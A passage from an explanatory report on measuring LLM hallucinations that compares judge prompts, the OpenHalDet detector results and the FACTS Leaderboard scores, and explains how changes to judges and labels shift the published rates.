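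Labels like these would make a good detector look poor. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 labelled 243 of Llama-3-8B's 300 answers as hallucinations, including 133 of the 134 that the annotator had flagged. Measured against these labels, a detector that always agreed with the annotator would appear to miss 110 of the 243.

The factual prompt was also longer and laid out as a decision tree, so Valjakka and colleagues checked whether the format explained the gain. They wrote a structured version of the faithfulness prompt and a short version of the factual one, then tested all four prompts with GPT-5-mini on the 900 answers. For the faithfulness prompt, kappa was 0.409 in the short version and 0.305 in the structured one. For the factual prompt, it was 0.714 in the short version and 0.739 in the structured one. The gain came from the rule, and adding structure to the faithfulness prompt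 lowered agreement.

Removing true additions from sound answers more than halved the false-positive rate, which confirms that the additions caused many of the false alarms. GPT-5.6 Sol cut 140 answers that both annotators considered sound down to the core answer, though two of the extractions failed. On the other 138, GPT-5-mini, using the faithfulness prompt, stopped flagging 45 and newly flagged only four. It still flagged 32 of the shortened answers, so additions were not the only cause.

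Claude Opus 4.7 gained much less from the factual prompt, because its verdicts were already close to the annotator's under the faithfulness prompt. The faithfulness prompt told judges to treat the key as ground truth and use no outside knowledge, and GPT-5.4 may have followed that instruction more closely. Nobody labelled the answers by hand under the faithfulness rule, so the study doesn't show which model was the better judge. The results do show that two leading models can apply the same prompt very differently, which is a good reason to compare any judge with human labels before relying on it.

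A clear rule didn't make the smallest judges reliable. All seven judges passed a test of six simple cases, including one in which a correct answer also contained an extra true detail. But with the factual prompt, Llama-3-8B missed 85 of the 134 hallucinations in its own answers, up from 36 with the faithfulness prompt.

Older labelling methods agreed less with the annotator than most of the judges did when given the factual prompt. Several published tests of detectors count an answer as correct if its word overlap with the answer key, measured by ROUGE-L, exceeds 0.3 or 0.5. Even with a threshold tuned on other answers from the same model, ROUGE-L reached a kappa of only 0.35 to 0.47. Overlap also tends to fall as an answer gets longer, so a detector could raise its score on such a test just by tracking length. An entailment model at its standard threshold flagged 468 of the 499 sound answers.

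These results come from English questions with short reference answers, and from answers by three small, old models. One person assigned the main labels, and the researchers didn't record how often the annotators consulted outside sources. An output limit cut off 258 of the 900 answers, and agreement between the judges and the annotator was lower on those. Agreement also fell with length among complete answers. With the factual prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4 to 5 percent of answers of up to 32 tokens, and on 18 to 19 percent of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Their performance on short answers is therefore a poor guide to how well they would label a long report.

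### Sixteen detectors on the same replies

Li and colleagues designed OpenHalDet to remove some of the differences between tests. They ran 16 detectors on the same replies from four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using the same labels and measure. The table gives six detectors' AUROC on replies by Llama 3.1 8B, in percent, where guessing would score 50.

| Detector | Signal | Questions | Retrieved passages | Summaries | Mathematics | Code | Tool use |
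|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | The model's stated confidence | 68.5 | 61.2 | 55.9 | 66.4 | 58.8 | 54.5 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Agreement between repeated answers | 73.7 | 71.3 | 64.4 | 81.0 | 55.4 | 66.5 |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of meanings across repeated answers | 62.5 | 51.3 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 66.6 | 60.2 |
| Perplexity | How improbable the model found its own words | 76.0 | 70.8 | 64.4 | 78.3 | 63.8 | 83.2 |
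| EigenScore | Hidden states across repeated answers | 62.0 | 56.5 | 50.8 | 72.1 | 72.1 | 62.2 |
| SAPLMA | A classifier trained on hidden states | 81.0 | 78.0 | 66.6 | 83.3 | 71.2 | 93.2 |

EigenScore was the best of the 16 detectors on code but barely better than guessing on summaries. SelfCheckGPT did well on mathematics and poorly on code.

Scores also depended on which model wrote the answers. One detector prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true. On answers based on retrieved passages, it scored 73.0 with Llama 3.1 8B and 56.7 with Qwen3 8B.

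Detectors with access to a model's internals did not always score higher. On replies by Llama 3.2 3B, detectors that use only text averaged 66.1, those that use the model's probabilities averaged 66.5, and those that use its internal states averaged 65.9. Scores in the last group ranged from 56.7 for CCS to 75.5 for MIND.

SAPLMA learns from labelled examples, and Li and colleagues split every dataset into training, validation and test sets. It scored 93.2 on tool use after training on similar cases, so a company with no labelled data of its own shouldn't expect the same. Perplexity needs no training and still reached 83.2.

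GPT-4o-mini produced all the labels in OpenHalDet by comparing each reply with reference answers and any supplied context. Using the same labels for every detector makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't ensure that the labels are right. Errors are likely in the labels for summaries. The articles come from XSum, where three quarters of the journalists' summaries contain material that the article lacks. If GPT-4o-mini judged replies partly by their agreement with those summaries, some of its labels would not reflect whether the reply was faithful to the article. That might partly explain why no detector scored above 70 on summaries for any of the four models.

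### One model under different conditions

Published hallucination rates for models depend on the test in the same way, because a detector or judge produces them. The clearest comparison across conditions comes from Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, who tested 15 models on four kinds of task:

- **Documents:** the prompts of the first FACTS Grounding benchmark.
- **Images:** about 1,500 questions about pictures.
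- **Memory:** 2,104 short questions with answers in Wikipedia, which the model must answer without looking anything up.
- **Search:** 1,884 questions, many of which take several steps. Every model uses the same search engine.

According to Google DeepMind (2025), which developed the suite, Kaggle runs the tests and keeps the private half of the questions. The table gives the percentage of accurate replies for seven of the models in December 2025. The companies that made them have all released newer models since.

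| Model | Documents | Images | Memory | Search | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 61.8 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 52.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 41.0 | 30.7 | 60.0 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 41.5 | 16.0 | 67.9 | 45.9 |

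Gemini 3 Pro made 36 percent fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro from memory and 55 percent fewer with search, counting anything but a correct answer as an error. With documents it scored five points worse, and the margins of error (about two points either way) don't overlap. A model that knows more may be more inclined to add facts the document lacks, which would lower its score here, but the published scores don't show whether that is the reason. The contrast is even greater for o3, which ranked fourth of the 15 models from memory and fourteenth with documents. Scores on trivia questions could therefore mislead a company choosing a model for contract review.

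Declined questions also count against accuracy. Cheng and colleagues publish the share of questions that each model declined, so the share of wrong answers is roughly what remains after subtracting correct answers and declined questions. For images, they report how many replies contradict the picture, common knowledge or a list of facts that people wrote for each question. The table converts these figures into error rates, as percentages of all replies.

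| Model | Images, contradictory | Memory, wrong | Search, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7 | 22.2 | 11.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.2 | 34.9 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5 | 35.3 | 31.0 | 13.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.9 | 55.5 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34.9 | 16.4 | 9.6 |

GPT-5 mini has the lowest average accuracy of these five models but also the lowest error rate in every column. It declined 68 percent of the memory questions, whereas Gemini 3 Pro declined 1 percent. Which of them hallucinates less depends on how the evaluator treats unanswered questions, as with Artificial Analysis's hallucination rates.

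Subtracting one column from another doesn't give the effect of search, because the questions differ. Cheng and colleagues kept a memory question only if five open models had all failed it, and they dropped search questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. The form of the answer matters too. Claude Opus 4.5 was wrong in about 10 percent of its replies to these search questions, which have short answers. On HalluHard, where it also had web search but needed a source to support each claim it cited, its average rate was 30 percent.

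### New judges for the same documents

The document scores in the suite come from a second version of FACTS Grounding, which has the same prompts as the first. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 replaced Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges, and Cheng and colleagues slightly changed the judging prompt. The procedure is otherwise the same.

Cheng and colleagues compared old and new judges on 320 human-labelled replies, about 79 percent of which were labelled as grounded. Their published precision and recall figures imply the following error rates, in percent.

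| Judge | Version | Grounded replies failed | Ungrounded replies passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | First | 1 | 85 |
| GPT-4o | First | 12 | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | First | 21 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Second | 17 | 51 |
| GPT-5 | Second | 27 | 32 |

The new judges catch many more ungrounded replies, but they also reject more good ones. Their accuracy is 76 and 72 percent, below the 79 percent a judge would get by passing every reply. Cheng and colleagues chose the new judges by macro-F1, as Jacovi and colleagues had done for the first version.

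Stricter judges lower every model's score. If 80 percent of a model's replies were really grounded, these error rates would give it about 86 percent with the old judges and about 71 with the new ones, before any disqualifications. Published scores dropped by a similar amount. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8 percent on the first version, while Gemini 2.5 Pro has 74.2 on the second. Because the judges changed, that 74.2 being lower than the 83.6 percent Google DeepMind (2024) published for the older Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental doesn't show that Google's models got worse at using documents.

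The judges' error rates also depend on the sample. GPT-4o passed 32 percent of the ungrounded replies in the sample that Jacovi and colleagues used for the first version, but 71 percent in this one. The wording of the prompt may account for some of the difference, and the newer replies may contain subtler errors. The rates may also vary with the model being judged. If the new judges passed 32 and 51 percent of every model's ungrounded replies, a model that never wrote a grounded reply would still score about 42 percent before disqualifications, but o3 scored 36.2 and o4-mini 29.3. Either many of their replies were disqualified as evasive, or the judges caught their errors more often than those in the 320 test replies.
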